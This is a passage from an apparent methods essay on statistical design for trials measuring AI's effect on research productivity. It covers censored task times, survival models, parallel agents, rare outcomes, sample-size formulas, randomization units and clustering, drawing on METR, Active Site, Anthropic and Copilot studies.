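Dropping the unfinished tasks biases the result against AI when AI saves time, because more of the tasks done without AI will be unfinished. Suppose the median task takes 20 hours without AI, AI makes every task twice as fast, and the analyst leaves out any task that needs more than 40 hours. With a spread of 0.62, that removes 13% of the tasks without AI and 1% of the tasks with it, and the estimated speedup falls from 2× to 1.75×. With a spread of 1.0, it falls to 1.56×. Adding more tasks would make the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

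A survival model lets the analyst include unfinished tasks. Medical researchers use such models when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so their full survival times are unknown. Similarly, if an open task has 60 hours logged, the analyst knows only that it takes more than 60 hours. The analyst calculates the probability under the model of each finished task's recorded time, and the probability that each unfinished task takes longer than the hours logged so far. The analyst then chooses the estimates that make all these observations together most probable.

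The accelerated failure time model is the version that suits a withholding trial. It has the same form as METR's regression, so its AI coefficient converts directly into a speedup. The better-known Cox model estimates the factor by which AI raises the rate at which researchers finish open tasks, and that factor is not a speedup.

Survival models assume that observation of an unfinished task stops for reasons unrelated to how the task is going. That is usually true when the trial ends, but not when people give up, because they give up on tasks that are going badly. The programmers in METR's trial deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard, and treating those as tasks that merely ran out of time would make them look easier than they were.

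A simple estimate can be enough when a small part of a task's time is missing, but not when three weeks of a research project are. In METR's trial, 27 tasks had not gone through code review by the end, so Becker and colleagues filled in the average time that people spent on changes after review, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. As a check, they assumed an hour for these tasks in one condition and zero in the other, and then the reverse. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

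Time limits can also hide how long tasks really take. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from METR's benchmark of software tasks, which measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. A task that takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours could get about the same measured time as one that takes 1 to 10 hours, if both get one at all, because the long attempts never produce a measured time.

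*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in an experiment in which 151 participants, almost all professional developers, extended a web application. Nearly half did not work in one uninterrupted session, so the times recorded by the submission system included evenings and nights. The researchers emailed participants for their own estimates, then excluded the 11 remaining times above 16 hours. In the phase that compared work with and without AI, this rule removed five times from the group without AI and three from the group with it. Most of these were probably faulty timestamps, so the rule may have done no harm there, but it would remove real work in a lab where tasks often take more than 16 hours.

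Splitting long tasks into pieces, as METR asked its programmers to do, makes it easier to finish everything on time. It also gives long tasks more weight in the log estimate. If the example lab cut each 110-hour task into eleven 10-hour pieces, the pieces would outnumber the short tasks, and the log estimate would fall from 1.87× to 1.37×, closer to the 1.29× for total hours. But if the lab randomizes each piece separately, someone will have to continue without AI from code that AI wrote the day before. The lab also never observes what happens when a researcher gives an agent the entire project.

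Splitting tasks after they have been randomly assigned is worse than splitting them before, because hours per task fall if researchers with AI divide their work into more pieces, even when nobody saves any time. The safest rule is to fix the list of tasks before assignment, give all the pieces of a project the same condition and add up their hours.

### Hours when one person runs several agents

Even without AI, the time from start to finish is a poor measure of work. Jones and Nichols describe a task that took 81 minutes of work one day and 131 the next, a normal pattern that can't be seen from date stamps. Their developers used a stopwatch instead. Self-reports can also work. In METR's trial, the slowdown was 24% by the programmers' own figures and 25% by the length of their screen recordings of the same tasks.

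Both methods assume that a person works on one task at a time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once. In METR's late-2025 trial, some participants found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something unrelated while the agent was busy.

Suppose a researcher sets three agents to work on three tasks at one o'clock, moves between them all afternoon and finishes all three tasks at five. Without AI, each task would have taken four hours. The researcher did 12 hours' worth of work in four, a speedup of 3×, but timing each task from start to finish would show no speedup, because each still took four hours.

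The obvious remedy is to count each hour of a person's attention only once. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff. It added up the ten-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message, counting each window once even if that person was active in several sessions. The person with the largest time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. With only seven people and no random assignment, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in time savings comes from running agents in parallel.

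Counting each hour once gives the right total, but the researcher still has to divide the afternoon among the three tasks, and that division affects an average of logs. If the researcher records 80 minutes for each task, the log estimate is 3×. If the entries are three hours, 30 minutes and 30 minutes, the total is the same but the log estimate is 4.4×. A comparison of total hours gives 3× in both cases.

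Randomizing each task separately also makes time harder to attribute, because a researcher may start one task by hand while an agent works on another. If the researcher logs time spent checking on the agent under the manual task, AI will look better than it is. If the researcher counts time spent waiting for the agent toward the agent's task, AI will look worse than it is. With equal odds, only about half of a person's tasks allow AI, so fewer can run in parallel than in a normal week. METR suspects that, for this reason, its one-at-a-time design understated what AI can do, and proposes letting participants work on several tasks at once or giving them larger ones.

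The example lab could require researchers to assign every quarter-hour they work to exactly one task. Developers at the company Jones and Cullum studied similarly had to account for seven hours a day, or the system sent them increasingly urgent emails. They entered their hours at the end of the day because they kept forgetting to start and stop their timers. The quarter-hour rule would be enough for researchers who occasionally have a second agent running. For those who supervise several agents all day, hours per task mean little, and it makes more sense to compare what they finish in whole weeks with and without AI.

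## Measuring research results that are rare and uneven

If the lab compares what people finish instead of how long each task takes, it has to choose what to count. The discoveries its leadership cares about most, such as training ideas that work or findings that other teams build on, are rare, and making tasks faster may not produce many more of them.

### From faster tasks to more discoveries

Assume that a researcher in the example lab tests five ideas a year without AI and that one in ten leads to a major result, meaning one that another team goes on to use. The researcher then averages half a major result per year. With AI, the same researcher tests ten ideas, but people usually try their best ideas first, so the extra five are probably weaker. If only one in 25 of those succeeds, the yearly average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and a 2× speedup in testing ideas produces a 1.4× increase in major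 results.

Somebody also has to read what the AI produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote, so the bottleneck also affects work outside code review.

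Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. But they also warn about bottlenecks in the tasks that AI does not speed up. Economics may be an early example. AI writing now appears in 25% to 50% of working papers, and the number of working papers has grown substantially, but Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, found a smaller rise in the submission data.

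### How unevenly researchers produce results

In 1957, the physicist William Shockley published a study of productivity in research laboratories. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reports that in a typical laboratory in Shockley's data, more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction had written a major share of the papers.

Shockley's explanation was that publishing depends on several abilities whose effects multiply. He listed eight, from finding a good problem to persisting with revisions. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). Multiplying many factors produces a roughly lognormal distribution, as happens with task times when causes of delay multiply.

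Later research suggests that the shape of the distribution depends on the job. Aguinis (2015) found fewer "productivity stars" in work with a low ceiling on what one person can produce. Research has no obvious ceiling, and AI agents may raise any ceiling that exists.

The example lab's assumptions are fairly mild by comparison. With a spread of 0.8 in log output between people, the top tenth of researchers would produce 32% of the results in the long run. Luck makes actual counts look more uneven than that. At half a major result per person per year, about 65% of the staff would have none in a given year, and 27% would have none in four years. Shockley's figure of more than a third is higher, possibly because real laboratories are more uneven than the example or just because papers were rarer.

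### How many results a trial needs

When events occur independently, a count that averages E has a variance of E. Its standard deviation is √E, which as a proportion of the count is 1/√E. A small proportional error is about the same size as an error in the logarithm, so the log of the count has a variance of roughly 1/E. The log rate ratio is the log of one count minus the log of the other, and the variances add:

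variance of the log rate ratio = 1/E₁ + 1/E₀

Here E₁ is the number of results with AI and E₀ the number without it. The formula assumes the same number of researcher-years in each condition. It does not include the number of researchers, so a trial with 10,000 people and nine discoveries is about as imprecise as one with 100 people and nine discoveries.

If AI multiplies the rate of results by r, a total of E results splits into E × r/(1 + r) with AI and E/(1 + r) without. Setting δ = 2.8 × SE, as before, gives:

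E = 7.84 × (1 + r)² / (r × δ²)

If AI doubles the rate of results, r is 2 and δ is 0.69, so the trial needs about 73 results, with 49 expected with AI and 24 without. The table converts results into researcher-years by assuming an average of half a major result per person per year across both conditions.

| Increase in results | Results needed | Researcher-years | Time for all 300 researchers | Researcher-years with overdispersion of 3 | Time with overdispersion of 3 |
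|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 73 | 146 | 6 months | 440 | 18 months |
| 1.5× | 200 | 400 | 16 months | 1,200 | 4 years |
| 1.2× | 950 | 1,900 | 6 years | 5,700 | 19 years |

The last two columns allow for overdispersion, which is variation in counts beyond what independent random events would produce. It is usually measured by dividing the variance of people's counts by their average, which gives 1 for independent events. A value of 3 triples both the variance of the log rate ratio and the number of results needed.

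Three is an assumption, but the example lab could easily reach it. If each person spends a whole year in one condition, differences in productivity give an overdispersion of:

1 + 0.5 × (exp(s²) − 1)

where 0.5 is the average yearly count and s is the spread of log output. Combining the spread of 0.8 between people with the spread of 0.6 within a person gives an s of 1.0 and an overdispersion of 1.9. If results also tend to come in pairs, because one finding makes a second one easy, it rises to 2.9.

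Even the top row is optimistic for the results leadership cares about most. If only five findings a year change how the lab trains its models, collecting 73 of them would take almost 15 years, too long for the answer to be useful.

Counting something more common, such as merged improvements to the training code, gives a larger count but mixes trivial changes with important ones. The lab could weight each improvement by its value, but then a few large values dominate the total. If values are lognormal with a spread of 1.0 on the log scale, comparing total value takes 2.7 times as many events as comparing counts.

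Task times allow a much more precise estimate than counts of major results. The example lab records about 31,000 task times and 150 major results each year, and by the formulas above, a log ratio estimated from task times would have a variance over 500 times smaller. But task times measure the effect on speed, which may differ from the effect on results. If AI made idea testing 2× faster but raised the number of major results by only 1.4×, the lab would need 285 major results to detect the increase, rather than the 73 it would need if results also doubled.

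### A trial with 400 social scientists

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial in which results differed between a common outcome and a rarer one. In March 2026, Anthropic recruited researchers who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to its coding agent, Claude Code. It surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

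The table puts rough figures into the event formula to estimate how large an effect on papers such a trial could have missed. According to the recruitment notice from MIT, where the study ran, half of the participants would get access, so the control group probably also had about 400 people. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a baseline survey that gives differences in output between users of coding agents and other researchers as both numbers and percentages. Dividing the numbers by the percentages implies that an average participant starts about 2.5 projects and posts about 0.67 working papers in six months.

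| Outcome over six months | Expected number among 400 controls | Smallest detectable increase, independent events | Smallest detectable increase, overdispersion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 1,000 | 13% | 23% |
| Working papers posted | 270 | 26% | 47% |

The trial could therefore easily have missed a 20% increase in working papers, and perhaps a 40% one. Adjusting for each person's earlier output would increase the trial's power, and losing participants to follow-up would reduce it. By the same calculation, the 14% increase in projects would be statistically significant only if overdispersion was below about 2.4.

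Access also changed behavior less than one might expect. Anthropic found that 42% of those given Claude Code used AI for analysis, against 35% of the control group. The figures were 34% and 25% for data cleaning, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under different methods. If access changed how one researcher in ten worked, and those researchers wrote twice as many papers, the average would rise by only 10%. The share whose work changed may be higher, since some people probably switched from a chatbot to Claude Code for work they already did with AI.

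Six months is also a short time to produce a paper, so many of the papers that participants submitted in that time must have been started before the trial. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026) describes a similar registered trial that allows 24 months for such outcomes.

The extra projects might become extra papers in 2027, or they might be weaker ideas that people would once have skipped. The baseline survey cannot settle this. Regular users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same field and career stage, but Anthropic cautions that early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. The trial would almost certainly have detected an average increase of 75%, but it might not have detected an increase of that size limited to the few people who became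 regular users.

### A trial with nine successes

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial of 153 laboratory novices described in the first section. The novices worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet. To count as a success, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

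*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a carefully planned trial that had little power because so few participants finished. The planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With about 75 people in each group, that would have meant about 45 successes and 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people finished, four with AI and five without.

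With nine successes, split four and five, the log ratio has a variance of 1/4 + 1/5, or 0.45, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2× to 3×. The published interval, from a more exact method, is 0.24× to 2.62×, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The paper reports 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. This is higher than the one in four given earlier because the paper uses a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit.

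Partial progress looked better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including 69% against 55% for growing cells, which narrowly missed significance. It reached that goal about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.)

The same people attempted all the steps, and anyone who reached the tenth step of a task had also completed the nine before it, so a few strong participants in the AI group could have put it ahead on almost every step. The 21 to 1 split in AI's favor is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were separate coin flips. A split that lopsided would then happen by chance about once in 180,000 tries. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gave probabilities of 81% to 96%,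 depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, which is moderate evidence of a benefit.

### Milestones

Milestones help because more people reach them. For a success rate p in a group of n people, the log of the observed rate has a variance of (1 − p)/(np). Raising p from 6% to 60% makes this variance about 23 times smaller. A trial the size of Active Site's that measures a milestone 60% of people reach can therefore estimate proportional effects about as precisely as a trial that measures full completion with 23 times as many participants.

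The example lab could record when an idea gets its first test, when a second test repeats the gain, and when another team uses the result. We assume that a third of ideas pass the second test.

| Milestone | Number per year | Time to detect a 1.2× increase |
|---|---|---|
| First test of an idea | 1,500 | 8 months |
| Gain repeated in a second test | 500 | 23 months |
| Major result | 150 | 6 years |

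The earliest milestone is the easiest to measure but the least reliable guide to major results. If AI multiplies the number of first tests by 1.5 but the share that lead to major results falls from 10% to 7%, major results rise by only 5%. Something similar may have happened with the social scientists' projects. In Active Site's trial, the AI group was ahead at every step of assembling DNA except the last, which 16% of the AI group completed, compared with 18% of the internet group.

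The lab can't use the trial to check whether a milestone still predicts major results when people use AI, because comparing how many ideas turn into major results with and without AI would again take hundreds of major results. Old records can show that a milestone has never predicted much, in which case the lab should drop it. But a milestone that predicted major results before AI may have done so because reaching it took skill and effort. A first draft or a working prototype used to mean that somebody had thought hard about a problem for several weeks. Once an agent can produce one overnight, the number of drafts or prototypes mostly reflects how many agents people started.

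A repeated gain on a test set that the researcher did not choose is the best of the three measures for the example lab because it is harder to produce with little effort, even though detecting a 1.2× increase takes nearly two years. Detecting a 1.5× increase would take about five months, or 14 months with an overdispersion of three.

### Blinded quality ratings

A rating gives the lab information about every piece of work, not just the rare successes. Suppose each of the 300 researchers submits one project, half of them work with AI, and a senior colleague scores each project without knowing whether its researcher worked with AI. The minimum detectable effect is 5.6/√300, or 0.32 standard deviations of the scores.

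However, raters disagree, which adds noise. If disagreement accounts for half the variance in scores, the trial can detect only differences of at least 0.46 standard deviations in the projects' actual quality. Averaging the scores of three raters lowers this threshold to 0.37, but requires 900 reviews by people who have their own research to do.

Active Site could blind its assessors because they measured cells and DNA. Couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone tested them. Blinding is harder when raters judge research write-ups, because AI prose has a recognizable style and a rater who thinks AI wrote something may score it higher or lower for that reason. A partial remedy is to have the same AI model rewrite every submission into a standard format. Raters can then be asked to guess whether each researcher had access to AI, and if they guess right much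 more than half the time, the blinding has failed. METR also notes that success is harder to define for novel research than for an established laboratory protocol.

Polished writing can also mislead raters. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, discusses the complaint that fluent prose now hides weak reasoning from journal editors, and replies that paper counts and journal prestige were poor measures of scientific contribution well before AI. Both points apply to a lab, so raters should see the code and data as well as the text. The lab should first have them score some old projects blind, to check whether high scores went to the work that later proved useful.

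AI raters would be cheaper, and they have become very good at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors automated checkers catch in policy evaluation papers. The best model in February 2026 caught five in six, and by July one caught 99%. But a paper without errors may still not be worth writing. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that the automated reviewer it used "cannot be trusted in isolation". AI could reasonably check for errors while people judge importance.

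The lab also has to decide what to rate. When the researcher in the example tests ten ideas instead of five, the average quality of an idea falls, because the success rate drops from 10% to 7%, but the total value of the year's work rises. Average scores per project would therefore make AI look harmful. Rating only the projects that people choose to submit would favor AI too much, because researchers with more attempts can pick a better one. Rating everything a person did in a fixed period avoids both problems, but raters would have to judge a large and untidy body of work, and their scores would probably be noisier.

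### Indexes of several outcomes

An index combines several outcomes into one score. The analyst puts each outcome on a common scale by dividing it by its standard deviation, then takes the average. Random noise partly cancels. With k outcomes that all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average is:

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

A trial can average five standardized outcomes, each pair with a correlation of 0.3. If AI improves all five by the same number of standard deviations, the trial needs only 44% as many people as it would with one outcome. If AI improves only two of them by that amount and leaves the others unchanged, the trial needs 2.75 times as many people as it would with one of those two alone.

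Active Site's researchers did something similar after seeing how few people had finished. They pooled all five tasks in a single model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the range includes no effect and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, the estimate is better used to plan the next trial than treated as a finding of this one.

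The meaning of an index depends on its weights. In the social-science trial, projects started rose, but working papers posted and papers submitted did not. An equal-weighted index of the three could still have shown a gain, misleading anyone who values projects because they lead to papers. A lab that averaged ideas tested, code merged and major results would have the same problem, because AI inflates the first two most easily and they would account for most of any increase.

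The lab should fix the index's components and weights before the trial, include only outcomes it wants more of for their own sake, and publish each component next to the total. An index of repeated gains, blinded ratings and use by other teams would be defensible. If the index rises but use by other teams does not, the lab has learned that its staff produce more work that colleagues rate highly, but it does not yet know whether anyone needed that work.

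## Choosing what to randomize and how many researchers and tasks to include

A lab that times tasks can randomize each task separately, but a lab that counts results, or rates everything a person did in a quarter, has to keep each person or team in one condition long enough to produce something, which makes its estimates much less precise. The example lab needs about 360 tasks to detect a 1.2× speedup, and its staff finish that many in three days. To detect a 1.2× increase in output by randomizing people, it would need about 940 researchers, three times as many as it has.

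### Sample sizes for tasks, people and teams

Multiplying out the earlier formula for the number of tasks, N = (5.6σ/δ)², gives:

N = 31.4σ²/δ²

The same formula works for people if s², the variance of their log output, replaces σ². For people in teams of m, s² also has to be multiplied by a design effect, which allows for teammates having similar output:

N (people) = 31.4s²/δ²

N (people in teams) = 31.4s² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/δ²

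In the example lab, σ² is 0.38 and s² is 1.0. If we also assume that the correlation between teammates' output, ρ, is 0.1, the design effect for teams of ten is 1.9. All three versions assume that half the units get AI, and an uneven split would require more units.

| True speedup | Tasks, if the lab randomizes tasks | Researchers, if it randomizes people | Researchers, if it randomizes teams of ten |
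|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1,330 | 3,460 | 6,570 |
| 1.2× | 360 | 940 | 1,790 |
| 1.5× | 73 | 190 | 360 |
| 2× | 25 | 65 | 120 |

With 300 researchers, the lab could detect a 1.5× speedup by randomizing people but not by randomizing teams.

Randomizing tasks works well partly because the lab has so many of them, and partly because each researcher works in both conditions, so the differences between people mostly cancel. Adjusting for researchers' forecasts of how long each task will take helps account for the differences that remain. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that giving each programmer a separate baseline explained very little once the regression included the forecasts, presumably because fast programmers forecast short times for themselves.

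### Randomizing people

In a parallel trial, each person stays in one condition throughout, so the comparison includes both the lasting differences between people and the variation in each person's own output. These have standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 in log output, which combine to 1.0. With all 300 researchers split evenly, the standard error is 2 × 1.0/√300, or 0.115. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or 0.32, which is a speedup of 1.38×.

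If the true speedup were 1.2×, this trial would fail to detect it about two times in three, even if every researcher on staff took part. If only 100 took part, the minimum detectable effect would rise to 1.75×.

Running the trial for longer has limited benefit, because it averages out each researcher's good and bad periods (the 0.6) but not the lasting differences in output between researchers (the 0.8). Even if the trial ran long enough to eliminate the 0.6, the smallest effect the lab could detect would still be 1.30×.

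Differences in how much people gain from AI also add some noise, because they widen the spread of output in the AI group. At the assumed spread of 0.4 in log speedup, this only raises the minimum detectable effect from 1.38× to about 1.40×, if the people who gain most are no more or less productive than the rest. The increase is small because people's output varies much more than their benefit from AI.

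If a trial randomizes people, their task times are much less noisy than their output, but people would know their condition when they chose and defined their tasks. Someone who has AI for the next three months will list different work from someone who doesn't, and will probably forecast it differently too. The lab could ask everyone to list three months of tasks before it assigns conditions, but few researchers know their work that far ahead. Total output avoids this problem because what people choose to work on is part of what it measures.

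### Randomizing teams

Randomizing teams is worthwhile when the benefits of AI spread between colleagues. For example, a shared tool built with AI also speeds up the people working without AI, which shrinks the measured difference.

But teammates resemble one another. They share a manager, a codebase and a research direction that may or may not be working out, so ten people on one team provide less information than ten people from across the lab. To see how much less, suppose each person's log output has a variance of s² and any two teammates have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the team's total is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the team's average:

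variance of team average = (s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Without the correlation, it would be s²/m. The factor in the second pair of brackets is the design effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a paper on AI code review, uses the same correction for repeated runs of one task and reports an effective sample size, which is the number of observations divided by the design effect. For 30 teams of ten with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the lab's 300 researchers provide as much information as about 158 independent ones (300/1.9).

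Having only 30 units carries a second, smaller penalty. The 2.8 rule assumes that the spread is known, but the analyst has to estimate it from the teams themselves. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (Hunter, Miratrix and Porter, 2021) describes software for planning education trials, where whole schools are often the units. Its formulas use a t distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are units. For 30 teams, this raises 2.8 to 2.9.

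| Correlation between teammates (ρ) | Design effect | Independent researchers that 300 are worth | Minimum detectable speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 207 | 1.50× |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.59× |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 107 | 1.75× |

The correction grows as the number of teams falls. In the earlier table, 120 researchers, or 12 teams, were enough to detect a 2× speedup, but 15 teams would be safer.

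Bigger teams would not help much. With a ρ of 0.1, 30 teams of a thousand people would give less statistical power than 300 independent researchers, because the teams would still differ. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about marketplace experiments, where extra observations within existing groups soon add very little and more independent randomizations are needed. Very unequal group sizes are also a problem, according to the paper. If the example lab split its staff into 60 teams of five instead, and ρ stayed the same, it could detect an effect of 1.48×. But ρ might rise, since five people on one project have more in common than ten people in one department. The lab can estimate ρ from old output records before choosing a design.

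Whether to randomize teams or individuals depends on how much of AI's benefit leaks between teammates. Suppose that people without AI get a fraction f of the log speedup secondhand from their teammates. The measured log speedup in a trial that randomizes individuals is then (1 − f)δ, so the trial needs 1/(1 − f)² times as many people as it would without leakage. Randomizing teams of ten takes 1.9 times as many people as that no-leakage trial, so it gives more power only if f is above about 27%, even assuming that nothing leaks between teams.

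But leakage biases the estimate as well as reducing power. If f is 20%, randomizing people makes a true speedup of 1.5× look like 1.38×, and adding more people does not change that. A lab that mainly wants to know whether AI helps can tolerate an underestimate, but one that has to report the size of the speedup may prefer the noisier trial.

### When some people gain more than others

If AI gave everyone the same speedup, 400 tasks from two researchers would be as good as 400 tasks from two hundred. The task formula implies this because it depends only on the number of tasks.

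Suppose instead that log speedups vary between people with a standard deviation of τ. If chance picks J people for the trial, their average speedup will differ somewhat from the average among all the people the lab wants to know about, and this difference has a variance of τ²/J. It adds to the noise from the tasks:

variance = 4σ²/N + τ²/J

Adding tasks shrinks the first term but not the second. With 20 participants and the assumed τ of 0.4, the second term is 0.16/20, or 0.008, which alone gives a standard error of 0.089 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.25. The minimum detectable speedup therefore cannot fall below about 1.28×, however many tasks the trial includes. Using the t distribution, which matters with only 20 people, raises this limit to 1.30×.

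The lab should therefore spread a given number of tasks over as many people as it can. The usual instinct is instead to get as much data as possible from a few cooperative volunteers.

How much τ matters depends on whom the result is meant to describe. If the claim is only that AI sped up these 20 people on these tasks, the second term disappears because the trial observed all 20. Hunter and colleagues make the same distinction for schools. Their formula for a wider population of schools includes the variation in benefit divided by the number of schools, and their formula for only the schools in the trial omits it.

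A claim about the lab's whole staff falls in between. If the trial includes a fraction q of the staff, chosen at random, the second term becomes (1 − q)τ²/J, which shrinks as more staff join and reaches zero when everyone does. The table shows the minimum detectable speedup after ten weeks, when each participant has done 20 tasks.

| Participants | Tasks | Claim about the participants | Claim about the lab's 300 researchers | Claim about a large population of similar researchers |
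|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 1.19× | 1.35× | 1.36× |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1.08× | 1.13× | 1.15× |
| 300 | 6,000 | 1.05× | 1.05× | 1.08× |

If the lab collected the same 400 tasks from 200 people, with each person doing one task with AI and one without, the smallest effect that would support a claim about the whole staff would fall from 1.35× to 1.20×. The trial would also take one week instead of ten.

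A trial with the whole staff gives an unusually precise estimate, but only for that staff, during those weeks, with the models they had. The estimate doesn't cover next year's hires or other labs. A regulator who wants to know how much AI speeds up frontier labs in general has a sample of one lab, however many tasks it logged. The (1 − q) factor also assumes that participants were chosen at random. If 280 people take part and the 20 who refuse are the heaviest users of AI, the formula wrongly implies that almost nothing is missing.

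The value of 0.4 for τ is an assumption, and METR's 2025 trial provides little evidence about it. About three quarters of the 16 programmers were slower with AI, but chance could produce a similar split even if AI slowed everyone by the same 19%. With about 15 tasks each, the standard error of one programmer's speedup is around 0.32, so roughly 70% would look slower and 30% faster. The example lab could estimate τ better with 20 tasks from each of 300 people. The variance of their estimated speedups would be τ² plus 4σ²/20, so subtracting the second term would leave a usable estimate of τ².

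### When to cluster standard errors

These distinctions affect whether to cluster standard errors, which analysts often decide by habit. Clustering treats all of one person's tasks, or all of one team's members, as a single block instead of as independent observations. Many analysts cluster whenever observations in a group are correlated, reasoning that a wider interval is at least cautious.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster should depend on how observations were selected for the trial and assigned to conditions, not on whether they are correlated. An analyst should cluster if whole groups received the same condition, or if the groups in the data are a sample of a larger set that the claim is about. If neither is true, clustering makes the confidence interval too wide, possibly by a lot.

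In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) illustrated this by simulating ten million people in 100 groups. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly drew a random 1% of the people and assigned each person to treatment or control by coin flip. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals always contained the true average effect. The clustered standard error would have been right if the 100 groups had been drawn at random from a thousand and the goal had been to estimate the average effect across all thousand. The analyst has to know which situation applies, because the data can't show it.

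For the example lab, this gives fairly definite advice:

| What the lab randomizes | Who takes part | Whom the claim covers | Cluster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Whole staff | The staff | Nothing |
| Tasks | 20 people chosen at random | The staff | Person |
| Tasks | 20 people | Those 20 | Nothing |
| People | Anyone | Anyone | Person |
| Teams | Anyone | Anyone | Team |

In the first row, clustering by person would wrongly add τ²/J to the variance. After ten weeks the standard error would be 0.028 instead of 0.016, and the lab would lose two thirds of its information. A simple way to avoid this is to estimate each person's speedup separately and average the 300 estimates, using a standard error that reflects only the noise in each person's tasks. In the second row, clustering slightly overstates the standard error because the 20 people are 7% of the staff, but the difference is negligible.

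In METR's trial, it was unclear whether to cluster standard errors by programmer. Becker and colleagues did not do so by default, because they randomized tasks and did not draw their programmers at random from any list. They note that clustering would be appropriate for a reader who treats the 16 programmers as a random sample of a larger group. Most people who quote the 19% slowdown treat it as a fact about experienced programmers in general, so the wider interval from clustering is the relevant one for them. Clustering makes little difference in this trial, but with a τ of 0.4 and only 16 people, the standard error would have risen from 0.079 to about 0.13 and the slowdown would not have been significant.

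### Checking the formulas against corporate trials

Trials with software developers allow a rough check of the formula for people. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed three of them in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers or teams earlier access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The main outcome was pull requests per week.

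Accenture's trial had 316 developers in the final sample. With a spread of 1.0, the formula predicts a standard error of 2/√316, or about 11 percentage points, for the effect of being offered Copilot. The published figure is 9.7 points. For Microsoft's 1,521 developers, the formula predicts 5.1 points, or about 6 after adjusting for the many developers who were randomized in teams, which averaged six people. The published figure is 3.8 points.

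The formula is therefore about right for Accenture and somewhat pessimistic for Microsoft. Ignoring the teams, the published figures imply spreads of 0.86 for Accenture and 0.75 for Microsoft. Both are below 1.0, probably mainly because the analysis compares developers with their own earlier output, which removes some of the lasting differences between people. At those spreads, a trial with the example lab's 300 researchers could detect speedups as small as 1.32× and 1.27×, respectively.

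The headline result, which pools all 4,867 developers at the three companies, is much less precise. Its standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 6% to 46% and the minimum detectable effect is 29%. The formula gives a standard error of only about 3 points for a trial of that size.

Most of the gap arises because the headline figure is for developers who used Copilot, and many who were offered it did not use it. Converting the effect of being offered Copilot into the effect of using it scales up both the estimate and its standard error. At Microsoft, over the same weeks, this raised the standard error from 3.8 points to 22. Giving more weight to the periods when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot reduced it to 12.9.

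The manufacturer's trial shows even more clearly that a large headcount doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. It included 3,030 developers, 62% of the total, but its standard error was 43 points. It randomized whole teams, and the last team got access only about six weeks after the first, which left little time to compare teams with and without access. The pooled estimate weights each company by its precision, so the manufacturer counts for about 6% of the result, while Accenture, with a tenth as many developers, counts for 30%.

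Another limit of pooling is that the standard error of 10.3 points does not include differences between companies. Cui and colleagues point out that they have a sample of three companies for explaining those differences.

### What randomizing tasks misses

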